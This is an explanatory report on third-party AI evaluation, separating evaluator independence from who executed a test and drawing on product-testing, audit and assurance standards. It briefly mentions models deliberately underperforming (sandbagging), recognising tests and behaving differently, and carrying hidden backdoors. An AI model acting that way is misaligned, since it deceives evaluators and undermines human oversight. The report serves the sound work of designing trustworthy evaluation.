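# Independence and Execution in Third-Party AI Evaluation: Who Ran the Test, and How Readers Can Tell

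## What independence and execution mean in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests an AI model, or a product built on one, to establish what it can do, how it behaves and what risks it carries. The developer, the company that built the model, runs most evaluations because it already has the model, the computers and the staff. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing group Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Third-party evaluation is meant to remedy this by having someone outside the company, the evaluator, test the model or check the company's own testing, and then report to the public, to customers or to a government.

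How much a reader can trust an evaluator's account depends on independence and execution, which are easy to confuse. Independence is how free the evaluator is from the developer. Execution is what the evaluator did, such as running the test, watching the developer run it, or reading the results afterwards. A reader who is told in a press release that "an independent organisation evaluated the model" can't tell how independent the organisation was or what it did.

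### The steps of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a test of whether a model can break into computers. In this format, called capture the flag, the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.

Before any of that happens, somebody has to choose what to test, in this case hacking rather than biology or persuasion. Somebody then writes the tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the result. The Institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

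The developer supplies the model, usually choosing from many versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists intermediate checkpoints, variants with different later training, internal research models and builds for particular customers. Any of these can have safety filters on or off. The model also needs a harness, the software that feeds it tasks, gives it tools and collects its answers. Better tools and error handling can raise the score without any change to the model.

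A run is a single execution of the test on a stated version with stated settings. The executor is whoever starts and controls the run and first holds its raw outputs. Scoring those outputs is simple for a captured flag but much harder for open-ended answers, which human experts or another language model must grade against a written rubric. The analyst then decides which runs count and what to compare them with, and the publisher decides how much of this others can see.

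A different party can control each step. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which Singapore's government institute ran the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya's annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. The paper uses the term "execution without design" for a body that runs tests others wrote. Doing one step well does not correct an error in another. For example, an evaluator who writes excellent tasks and runs them honestly on the wrong version of a model gets accurate results for a version it did not mean to test.

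### First, second and third parties

The terms for an evaluator's relationship to the provider come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) calls an assessment first-party when the product's provider performs it, second-party when someone with a user's interest in the product performs it, such as a buyer, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Under this standard, a consultant who evaluates an AI system on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, regardless of whose name is on the report. The standard also includes regulators who enforce consumer-protection law among its examples of second parties, because they represent users, though most people probably wouldn't classify a government tester that way.

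Writers on AI have not all kept to this usage. ISO/IEC counts a laboratory that a developer hires and pays as a third party if it reaches its own conclusions, and warns against confusing these labels with the parties to a contract. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an early proposal for AI audits, similarly defines third-party audits as the work of "ostensibly independent parties" engaged for the purpose. But *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same laboratory a second party, because its third parties have no contract with the developer. *AI auditing* (2024) calls any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired laboratory "external" and keeps "third-party" for those whom the developer did not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

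Developers also use the term broadly. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three forms of outside evaluation: adversarial probing by a network of recruited experts, assessments by specialists such as government institutes, and research that the company supports. The ISO/IEC sense, in which a third party is neither the developer nor its customer, seems the most useful here. Payment should be stated separately, because the label has too many meanings to show whether the evaluator was paid.

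### Independence in fact and in appearance

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator can have one without the other. It may judge a developer's models fairly even though its whole budget comes from that developer, or it may have no ties to anyone but have made up its mind in advance.

Accountants have worked on this problem for longer. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind (an older term is "independence in fact") means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that this judgement was compromised. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, uses nearly the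 same wording. The outsider in this test is hypothetical and knows all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or should know. Real readers of an AI evaluation cannot inspect anyone's state of mind, and they learn about the circumstances only if somebody writes them down.

An evaluator can be quite dependent on a developer without being paid by it. GAO's examples of circumstances that can compromise an auditor's independence include undue dependence on income from a single client, but many others concern the terms of the work: interference with what the auditor examines, unreasonable time limits, power to overrule the content of the report, and the threat of replacement after a disagreement. Outside evaluators of AI face several of these. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluation typically happens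 when a developer opts in or when it commissions and pays for the work, and that the developer controls the terms either way. The paper also cites reports of restricted access to model details and very short deadlines.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result only partly protects independence because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the evaluator may still believe that the next contract or continued access depends on a favourable finding. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI evaluators may struggle to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers. Disclosure is an easier safeguard. *Audit Cards* (2025) includes a checklist on which auditors state their relationships with the developer, any past payment from it, and which parts of the system it did not let them access.

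Adan and colleagues use a wider definition, under which an evaluation is independent only if the evaluator can judge and publish without undue influence, has the means to run and repeat tests, and can keep going over time. All three are worth having, but the definition makes it hard to ask whether independent evaluators also run their own tests, because it already partly answers that question, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. Defining independence and execution separately avoids this problem.

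### Four grades of execution

Product testers and financial auditors distinguish running a test from watching one or reading about it. Four grades of execution adapt that distinction to AI evaluation. The grades help describe an evaluation and do not imply approval of anyone.

- In an **evaluator-run test** the evaluator is the executor, on its own equipment or through access that the developer provides.
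- In a **witnessed test** the developer executes while the evaluator watches and can check the set-up.
- In a **records review** the evaluator examines logs, reports or data from runs that it neither executed nor watched.
- A **developer-reported result** comes from the developer's own statement, and nobody outside has checked the run.

A developer could inflate its model's results by supplying a better-behaved version than the one it sells, discarding bad runs, or altering the scores. The grades differ in how much of this they prevent.

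| Grade | Swapped model version | Discarded runs | Altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator-run | Possible, unless a further check ties the tested model to the deployed one | Excluded on the developer's side | Excluded on the developer's side |
| Witnessed | Possible, for the same reason | Excluded during the session; earlier rehearsals stay out of sight | Excluded if the witness leaves with the raw outputs |
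| Records review | Possible | Possible, unless outside evidence fixes how many runs took place | Detectable by rescoring, if the raw outputs are complete and genuine |
| Developer-reported | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first column is hard to verify. When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, nothing in the answers proves which model wrote them. Watching the test doesn't solve this, because the observer sees only a name on a screen, unlike someone at a crash test, who can see the car. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor could compare statistical "signatures" of behaviour between the tested model and the deployed one.

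Results can still be misleading when the evaluator runs the test. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions, the model may deliberately underperform (which researchers call sandbagging), or the evaluator may discard runs it finds embarrassing. The table covers only misconduct by the developer.

A developer-reported result, at the bottom of the table, is still some evidence, because a company that lies about its tests risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. But a reader can't tell from the result alone whether the report is honest or flattering.

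Each run gets its own grade, so one report can contain several grades. If a developer reports a hundred results and the evaluator repeats ten of them, the ten repeats are evaluator-run. The repeats also give some indirect support to the other ninety results, which depends on who picked the ten.

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose measure how deep an auditor's access goes and how confident its conclusions can be. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors run their own private tests for perhaps a few weeks and otherwise largely trust what the company tells them. AAL-2 takes months and adds internal documents, interviews and the repetition of a sample of the company's own tests. This can expose cherry-picked results, but not problems in anything the auditors did not sample. AAL-4 is supposed to catch deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues considered it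 infeasible when they published the proposal in January 2026. Evaluators already run their own tests at the lowest level, and much of what the higher levels add is access to records, so running the test is valuable but does not settle how much an evaluator knows about the company.

### Independence and execution vary separately

Two of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied show that independence and execution can vary separately. Masakhane, an African research community, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) called Uhura and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This was evaluator-run testing, but OpenAI supplied free credits for access, and several co-authors had affiliations with a model provider. These ties may not have affected any scores, but a reader would want to know about them. A team at Qhala instead wrote a critique of the medical benchmark HealthBench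 from public documents. The team needed no credits and could criticize the benchmark's design freely, but it ran no models and so had no new measurements to offer.

A paid consultant under the developer's control could likewise execute every run personally, and ISO/IEC would still call the work first-party.

### What a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why execution matters, and when it matters less than one would think. Half of 1,000 models are safe, so the probability that a model is safe before any test is 50%. A safe model passes 95% of the time, so 475 of the 500 safe models pass.

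Suppose 500 of 1,000 models are safe, and 475 of those safe models pass either test. If unsafe models pass a developer-reported test 40% of the time, 200 of them pass, so 475 of the 675 passing models are safe, or about 70%. If unsafe models pass an evaluator-run test only 15% of the time, 75 of them pass, so 475 of the 550 passing models are safe, or about 86%. In this example, a pass is stronger evidence of safety when the evaluator runs the test.

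Who ran the test hardly matters when the result is a failure, because in this example the developer's incentives only push towards a pass. The probability of safety is about 8% after a failed developer-reported test and about 6% after a failed evaluator-run test.

An unsafe model can pass because the test misses its dangerous ability, or because somebody turns a fail into a pass. Suppose the developer knows its model well and misses only 10% of the unsafe ones (50 of 500), but then turns a third of the other 450 fails into passes by rerunning, choosing a milder version or dropping results. In total, 200 unsafe models pass, which gives the 40%. The evaluator knows the model less well and misses 15%, but turns no fails into passes, so only 75 pass.

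Having the evaluator run the test removes the conversions but doesn't reduce the misses, which depend on access and on elicitation, the skill of drawing out what a model can do. If the evaluator gets three days and a version that refuses dangerous requests, and now misses 60% of unsafe models, then 300 of them pass, and a model that passes has only a 61% chance of being safe (475 of 775). The developer's own report, at 70%, is then better evidence. With these numbers, that is true whenever the evaluator misses more than 40% of unsafe models.

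This case is realistic. The AI Security Institute lists prompt design, further training, circumvention of safeguards and extra software among its ways of drawing out a model's abilities, and it wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come near the limit of those abilities. Its quickest tier of tests takes a few days, and the Institute had low confidence that these tests would show the most advanced abilities. Brundage and colleagues likewise say an AAL-1 audit cannot detect capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Several of the Institute's methods work far better with access that only the developer can grant.

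Nobody publishes how often evaluators miss unsafe models, because calculating that rate would require knowing which models are unsafe. The closest substitutes are how many days the evaluator had, which version it tested, and whether the safety filters were on.

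## How product testing and financial audit distinguish running from witnessing

Laboratories that test electrical products sometimes work on the manufacturer's premises, because moving a large machine is expensive and the manufacturer may already own the test equipment. They have therefore had to define what counts as running a test. Financial auditors face a similar problem, because the company has already counted its own stock and kept its own books before they arrive. Both professions have written rules on how far they may rely on work done by the company they are checking, and many of these rules carry over to AI evaluation.

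### Four stages of testing at the manufacturer's site

The International Electrotechnical Commission runs the IECEE, a system in which national certification bodies recognise one another's test certificates for electrical products. An approved laboratory normally does the testing, but IECEE's *Utilization of Customers' Testing Facilities* (2019), a draft revision of the system's rules, sets out four stages under which a certification body may use the manufacturer's own laboratory instead. The current edition took effect in September 2024, according to IECEE's list of documents, and may differ from the draft in details such as visit intervals. The four stages remain, and Australian regulators' guidance for their Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS), *Acceptance of components listed in IECEE CB test reports* (2025), still refers to all of them.

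Older test reports use different names for the stages. These names are shown in brackets below and come from EESS's *IECEE CB test reports acceptance* (2023). "Outside staff" means people from the approved laboratory or the certification body, or a local representative whom the certification body has qualified.

| Stage | Who operates the equipment | Who watches | How often outside staff return | Who signs the test report |
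|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tested at manufacturer's premises, TMP) | Outside staff | No separate witness | For every test; they also recheck the facility each year | Outside staff sign "tested by"; a colleague signs "approved by" |
| 2 (witnessed manufacturer testing, WMT) | Manufacturer's staff | Outside staff, for every test | For every test; they also recheck the facility each year | Manufacturer signs "tested by"; outside staff sign "witnessed by" and "approved by" |
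| 3 (supervised manufacturer testing, SMT) | Manufacturer's staff | Outside staff, for part of each new test programme | For part of each new programme; yearly assessment, full reassessment every three years | Manufacturer signs "tested by"; outside staff sign "witnessed by" and "supervised by"; either side may sign "approved by" |
| 4 (recognised manufacturer testing, RMT) | Manufacturer's staff | Outside staff, for part of some programmes | At least yearly, to witness some tests and assess the facility; assessors from the wider system visit at the start and every three years | Manufacturer signs "tested by" and "approved by"; outside staff sign "supervised by", and "witnessed by" only for tests they witnessed |

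At every stage, the certification body reviews the work and signs the certificate. The stage applies to the test programme, so a facility with Stage 4 approval can also work at a lower stage, and its report then gives the lower stage. If two facilities with the same owner share a programme, the certificate has to name the higher stage, which involves less outside participation. The Australian guidance adds that a report covering more than one type of testing must show which type applied to each test.

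At Stage 2, the manufacturer only operates the equipment. The outside staff who witness the test write the test programme, check the set-up and instrument calibration, follow the recording of the data and confirm that the product met the requirements. At Stages 3 and 4, the manufacturer can also write the programme, and the outside staff approve it.

A higher stage therefore means more trust in the manufacturer, which has to earn it. A new facility starts at Stage 1 or 2. To reach Stage 3, it must complete five test programmes at Stage 2 or keep that status for two years. To reach Stage 4, it must complete five more programmes at Stage 3. At Stages 3 and 4, it must also take part in the available proficiency tests, which compare laboratories' results. A facility that fails its checks drops to a lower stage or loses its registration. The certification body's experts may enter during working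 hours without an appointment, take samples and repeat tests. The facility must keep its original test data for at least ten years and may not advertise its status.

The IECEE doesn't claim that any of this makes the facility independent. An independent laboratory cannot serve as a customer's testing facility, because the facility's owner must have a substantial business interest in the product. The independence has to come from the people who test, watch or review.

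IECEE and the Australian regulators disagree about how much of the testing outside staff must watch. Under IECEE's rules, a certificate has the same status whether the tests took place in an approved laboratory or at a manufacturer's facility. The Australian regulators want test reports that are independent of the manufacturer's own results, so they accept Stages 1 and 2 for certification but refuse Stages 3 and 4, in which outside staff no longer watch all the testing. They issued EESS's clarification after finding that certifiers applied the requirements inconsistently.

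As an exception, EESS accepts a Stage 3 test of a component inside a larger product, provided that outside staff run or fully witness the tests of the complete product for hazards such as electric shock, overheating and fire. An AI evaluator could apply the same reasoning to a safety filter. The developer's own test of the filter matters less if the evaluator also tests the complete product with the filter in place.

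### One benchmark run at each stage

Suppose a developer wants an outside body to vouch for its model's score on 200 hacking tasks, with one attempt per task. An evaluator that runs the tasks from its own office is like an approved laboratory working in its own building.

At Stage 1, the evaluator's staff go to the developer's office and start the run there, perhaps using the developer's computers and harness. The evaluator is still the executor, but it now depends on equipment it did not build. It would have to check, for example, that the harness does not retry failed tasks without recording the failures.

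At Stage 2, one of the developer's engineers starts the run. The evaluator chooses the tasks and settings, reads the configuration before the run, stays until the last task finishes, and takes a copy of the raw outputs. In place of calibration, the evaluator could first run an older model with a known score on the same harness. If its score is far too high or too low, the test setup is faulty.

At Stage 3, the developer may write the test plan, and the evaluator approves it. If the evaluator watches 40 of the 200 tasks, those 40 results are witnessed. A press release that called the whole benchmark "witnessed" would be wrong about the other 160, which get a records review at best.

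At Stage 4, the evaluator might not watch any of this benchmark. It approved the plan, watched part of another test in the spring, and assessed the developer's facilities within the past year. The developer runs and scores all 200 tasks and writes the report. If the evaluator then examines the logs, this is a records review, but if it reads only the final score, the result is still developer-reported.

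At Stage 3, a developer that knows in advance which 40 tasks the evaluator will watch can be careful with those and careless or dishonest with the rest. The evaluator could instead let the developer finish all 200 tasks and only then choose 40 at random to check. If somebody had altered the results of 10 tasks, the sample would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

### What laboratories and inspection bodies must declare

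ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and IECEE applies its relevant requirements to manufacturers' facilities as well as to outside laboratories. Under the 2017 edition, a laboratory must clearly identify any results in its report that came from an external provider, such as a subcontractor. It must also identify data the customer supplied, and add a disclaimer if those data could affect the validity of the results. The laboratory must report where the work was done, even if that was the customer's site. If the customer supplied the sample, the laboratory must state that the results apply to the sample as received.

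The phrase "as received" would be useful in AI evaluation, because an evaluator that reports results for "the model as received" makes no claim about the model that customers get.

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is evidence that a laboratory is competent and manages threats to its impartiality. It does not show that the laboratory is a third party, because many accredited laboratories belong to the manufacturers whose products they test.

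The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, sorts these bodies into three types by their ties to the things they inspect. A Type A body is independent of the parties involved and may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. A Type B body is a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body is also part of such an organisation, but it need not be a separate part and may inspect for outsiders, with safeguards to keep inspection apart from the organisation's other work.

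By analogy, a developer's internal safety team that tests only its own company's models would be Type B if it were a separate unit. A developer that also tested a rival's models would be Type C. A consultancy that neither builds nor uses the models could be Type A even if the developer paid it. None of the types indicates who ran a test, since even a Type A body can review files without running anything itself.

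### How auditors rank evidence

The PCAOB sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Under its *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. For an AI evaluator, the transcripts the harness saved during the run are closer to an original than a spreadsheet of scores someone made later.

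More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, either. A thousand developer-reported scores are still developer-reported.

AS 1105 also defines the procedures that auditors use to gather evidence. Four of them correspond closely to what an AI evaluator might do:

- Inquiry is seeking information from knowledgeable people inside or outside the company. An evaluator might ask an engineer how many runs took place.
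- Inspection is examining records, or physically examining an asset. An evaluator might read the logs of those runs.
- Observation is looking at a process while others perform it, as when an auditor watches the company's staff count stock. An evaluator might watch the developer's engineer carry out a run.
- Reperformance is independently carrying out a procedure or control that company staff originally performed. An evaluator might run the benchmark again.

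AS 1105 mostly ranks sources of evidence rather than these procedures, though asking company staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works. Another PCAOB standard, AS 2201, ranks the procedures for tests of a company's internal controls. From least to most evidence, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance. This ranking puts observation below inspection of documents, whereas the grades of execution put a witnessed test above a records review.

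The two orders differ because the auditor of a control wants to know whether it worked all year. The PCAOB warns that observation provides evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched. An auditor who sees staff count stock carefully on 31 December doesn't learn how they counted in June or how they would have counted unobserved.

An AI evaluator who watches a test run likewise learns what the staff did that day. This is better evidence for the claim "the model scored 61% in this run" than a log the developer hands over later. But a year of complete logs would be stronger evidence than one afternoon of watching for the claim "we test every model this way before release".

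The logs have to be complete. Auditors who rely on a company's records must test their accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both. Completeness is harder to test in AI evaluations, because somebody can delete one log and the rest will still be genuine. Under a separate rule, when a company gives the auditor electronic information it received from outsiders, the auditor must find out where the information came from and test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented changes. This rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). An evaluator is in the same position when a developer forwards a contractor's test results.

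The PCAOB also does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items to the whole population, though examining only suspicious items may find more errors. Similarly, an evaluator who repeats the 40 strangest results out of 200 learns only about those 40.

### Who does what in an assurance engagement

Accountants also give opinions on matters other than past accounts, such as a company's emissions. The international standard for this work is the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, usually called ISAE 3000. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that AI auditors should build on this standard instead of inventing their own rules about independence and reports. Brown's firm, BABL AI, audits AI systems and lobbied the European Commission to adopt the standard for audits of large online platforms,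 so it has a stake in the argument.

As Brown explains, ISAE 3000 has five parties. In the benchmark example, the developer is the responsible party, which owns the subject matter. The measurer or evaluator runs the 200 tasks and scores them. The engaging party commissions the assurance work and could be the developer or a regulator. The practitioner is the independent professional who gives the conclusion, and the intended users are the customers or officials who rely on it. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The developer may also be the measurer or evaluator, so "evaluator" doesn't imply an outsider here, though it does in most writing on AI.

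The type of engagement also depends on who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter, and the practitioner gives assurance on the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. "Attestation" has a different meaning here than in hardware attestation, where a machine signs a statement about the code it ran.

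Separately, a practitioner can give either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance ends in a positive opinion, for example that the developer has stated its benchmark score correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and so gives a weaker conclusion, that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest a material misstatement.

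Either level of assurance can go with either type of engagement. A practitioner can therefore give reasonable assurance on a benchmark that the developer ran with no outsider present, if the records and controls are good enough. A reader can't tell from the term "reasonable assurance" who ran the test, and has to look for the type of engagement as well.

Brown concedes that the framework lacks agreed criteria for how an AI system should behave. The European platform audits required reasonable assurance under a method modelled on ISAE 3000. Audit firms could answer questions about procedures, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but struggled to assess what the algorithms did. Accountants wrote a dedicated standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, which applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025). AI may also need its own standard,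 even if Brown is right that the basic structure already exists.

### Why watching a screen proves less

The analogy with product testing is weakest on whether the product in use is the one that was tested. A kettle stays the same after it passes. IECEE's rules require the test sample to be representative of production, and the certification body can take another sample and compare. An evaluator that reaches a model over the internet holds no sample, and the developer can replace the model overnight without changing its name. Manufacturers also change their designs after certification, but they can't replace all the kettles they have already sold.

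Applying IECEE's rules for change to AI would be demanding. At Stage 4, outside staff must return to witness tests when the manufacturer tests a new type of product or a new feature that affects compliance, including software, or when it uses new equipment or newly qualified staff. Nearly every release of a leading AI model would meet one of those conditions. At Stage 3, repeat tests after a modification do not normally count as a new programme that needs a witness. That might be sensible for a kettle with a new handle, but a small amount of further training can change an AI model's behaviour in ways nobody thought to test for.

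A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it, so even an honest witness in the laboratory would have accurately recorded a pass. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. PCAOB's warning that people may act differently under observation applies to the developer's engineers, and in AI evaluation it applies to the model too. The model could recognise a test just as easily if the evaluator ran it. Tasks that resemble ordinary use would help, as would comparing the results with the model's behaviour after release.

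Variable outputs also let a developer inflate a score without altering any results. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving each of the 200 tasks independently. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a single run will usually score between 53% and 67%. A developer that runs the benchmark ten times and publishes only the best run will report about 65% on average. Witnessing does help here, provided that the developer agrees beforehand that the witnessed run is the one that counts.

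The random check of 40 tasks does much worse. In a ledger, a single entry that doesn't match its invoice is reason to investigate. But two runs of this model on the same task will give different results 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the evaluator repeats 40 tasks, about 19 will come out differently even if nobody has altered the results, so a few altered scores would go unnoticed. Real benchmarks are less noisy than this, because a model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, but the evaluator still has to decide in advance how large a difference would count as a discrepancy. Brown writes that assurance standards have not yet settled several questions for AI, including how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

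Rescoring the saved outputs avoids the noise of rerunning the model, which is another reason for a witness to take a copy of those outputs.

A witness to an AI evaluation may see little of the test itself. A benchmark may run hundreds of tasks at once on a computer in another city and produce more text than anyone could read that day. The witness sees a progress bar displayed by the developer's software.

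IECEE allows outside staff to witness specific tests by live video, but only after an on-site assessment that covers the video equipment, and never as the sole form of supervision. Watching an AI test over a shared screen is a weaker form of witnessing, because the operator also chooses which window to share. A witness would do better to examine the configuration before the run starts, the version identifier the system returns with each answer, and a full copy of the raw outputs as the run produces them.

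## Written criteria for independence: AEF-1 and the law

AI evaluators have only recently begun to write rules about independence like those that accountants and product testers work under. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, the nonprofit research group that founded and chairs the Forum, lists it on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. The European Union, Illinois and California have also adopted texts on independent evaluators or auditors, although their requirements differ a lot.

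A ticked box on a checklist is only a claim by whoever ticked it. Outsiders can more readily believe the claim if the evaluator publishes a supporting document, such as a contract clause or a declaration of shares.

### The conditions in AEF-1

AEF-1's conditions apply to a particular evaluation. An evaluator can therefore meet them at one developer and fall short at another.

The evaluator must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). According to Adan and colleagues, the minimum is open-ended query access, which lets the evaluator ask the model anything, and the ideal is access to the model's internals.

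How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. An evaluator can find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice by asking it medical questions. Showing that a model has no backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) would probably require more access, because tests that only send questions and read answers have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues object that AEF-1 doesn't describe concretely when each type of access is necessary. The evaluator and the developer have to settle this between them, and the developer can refuse.

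The evaluator also needs enough computing power for iterative and exploratory testing. This matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator that has enough computing power for 300 attempts has about a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A finding of "no dangerous behaviour" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator gives the number of attempts.

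The time condition requires that the evaluator have long enough for a thorough assessment. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own harness or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. Existing tests can still find obvious problems in that time. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version the evaluator spent a month on may not be the one customers get.

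Analytic autonomy is the evaluator's control over the scope, methods and presentation of its findings. A developer can interfere with just one of these. For example, it might allow any method but restrict testing to hacking when the evaluator is more worried about biological risks. Or it might leave the tests alone but ask the evaluator to move the worst result to an appendix. Readers can see the report's scope and layout, but they can't tell whether the evaluator would have chosen them.

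Transparency of method is easier to check, because a reader can see whether a report gives the tasks, settings and scoring rules. Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of this, since published test questions may end up in the next model's training data, and detailed transcripts of biology tests could help somebody make a weapon. An evaluator can still describe how it wrote, ran and scored the questions without publishing them.

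The AI Evaluator Forum also opposes payment that depends on results. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers evaluators who have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. They should not accept any payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings, under the letter's terms. A reward could be something other than money, such as early access to the developer's next model. Evaluators may still accept a flat fee.

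The conditions that Adan and colleagues list don't require the evaluator to execute the runs. Adan and colleagues do seem to assume that it runs at least some tests, since the query access and computing power they list would be of little use to an evaluator that only read records. But an evaluation could meet every condition and still mix the evaluator's own results with results that the developer supplied, so meeting the conditions doesn't show who ran the test behind any particular result.

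*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* comes closer to a rule about who runs the tests. It proposes that evaluators should "conduct or supervise authorized testing" as well as review evidence. That would normally mean the evaluator either runs the test or witnesses it, and a report would still have to state which.

### Safeguards against conflicts of interest

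An evaluator can have all the access it wants and still have a reason to favor the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for the least demanding auditor. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period.

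Someone who leaves a developer to become an auditor may have to judge systems that they or their friends built, and may still own shares in the company. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to impress it. A cooling-off period helps with this second problem by delaying the job, but it helps less with the first if the person keeps the shares.

Long cooling-off periods would make hiring difficult in such a small profession. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. If most people who understand how to train a frontier model work for the companies that train them, a ban of several years would exclude many of the best candidates. An evaluation organisation could instead hire them immediately but keep them away from their former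 employer's models for a fixed period. This would work for a large organisation but perhaps not for one with five staff.

The Forum's letter also states that frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it. An evaluator that sells a developer consulting services worth ten times its evaluation fee could lose much more than the fee by publishing a harsh report. The word "significant" makes the limit on other business hard to judge, but an evaluator could make it easier by declaring what else it sells to the developer and what share of its income comes from those sales.

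Readers can easily lose track of a declaration made in a single report. A public register, updated by the evaluator whenever its funding or staff interests change, would let them compare declarations from year to year and see whether an interest declared in one report was missing from the next.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. On his reading, its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 cannot address a developer's power to withhold future access.

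He illustrates this with an invented case. A brother and sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up. The brother worries that a critical report will cost him both the job and any further evaluations.

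The case is deliberately extreme, and most readers would distrust the evaluation if they knew the facts. But a declaration that covered only the brother's current job and his own shares would reveal almost none of them. A longer declaration that also covered past jobs, pending offers, the holdings of close relatives and the interests of major donors could reveal many of them.

Dependence on future access is harder to address, because the developer doesn't have to threaten the evaluator, who already knows that the developer can invite someone else next time. A contract that guarantees access to the developer's next several models, whatever the findings, could partly remedy this. The evaluator would have less to fear from one unfavorable report, although the contract would eventually come up for renewal.

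### What each document can show

Developers that give outsiders non-public access typically use custom contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. The contract is the best evidence for several criteria, so an evaluator could ask for permission to publish the clauses on access, payment and publication while keeping the rest confidential.

The table sets out what evidence an evaluator could publish for each criterion and how far that evidence would go.

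| Criterion | Document that would support it | What a reader can check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical access | Access clause, with a list of requests and refusals | Whether the access was deep enough for the report's conclusions | That the developer supplied the model it named |
| Computing resources | Funding statement and a log of attempts per task | Whether there were enough attempts to find rare behaviour | That the log includes every attempt |
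| Time | Dates on which access began and ended | The number of working days | That access worked throughout and the model did not change |
| Control over scope and methods | Contract clause and a dated test plan | Whether the report departs from the plan, and why | That the developer did not shape the plan in earlier conversations |
| Control over presentation | Publication clause and redaction log | Who could remove text, what type of text they removed and why | That the evaluator did not soften the draft in advance |
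| Transparency of method | Published tasks or samples, settings and scoring rules | Whether somebody else could repeat the test | That the evaluator followed the published method |
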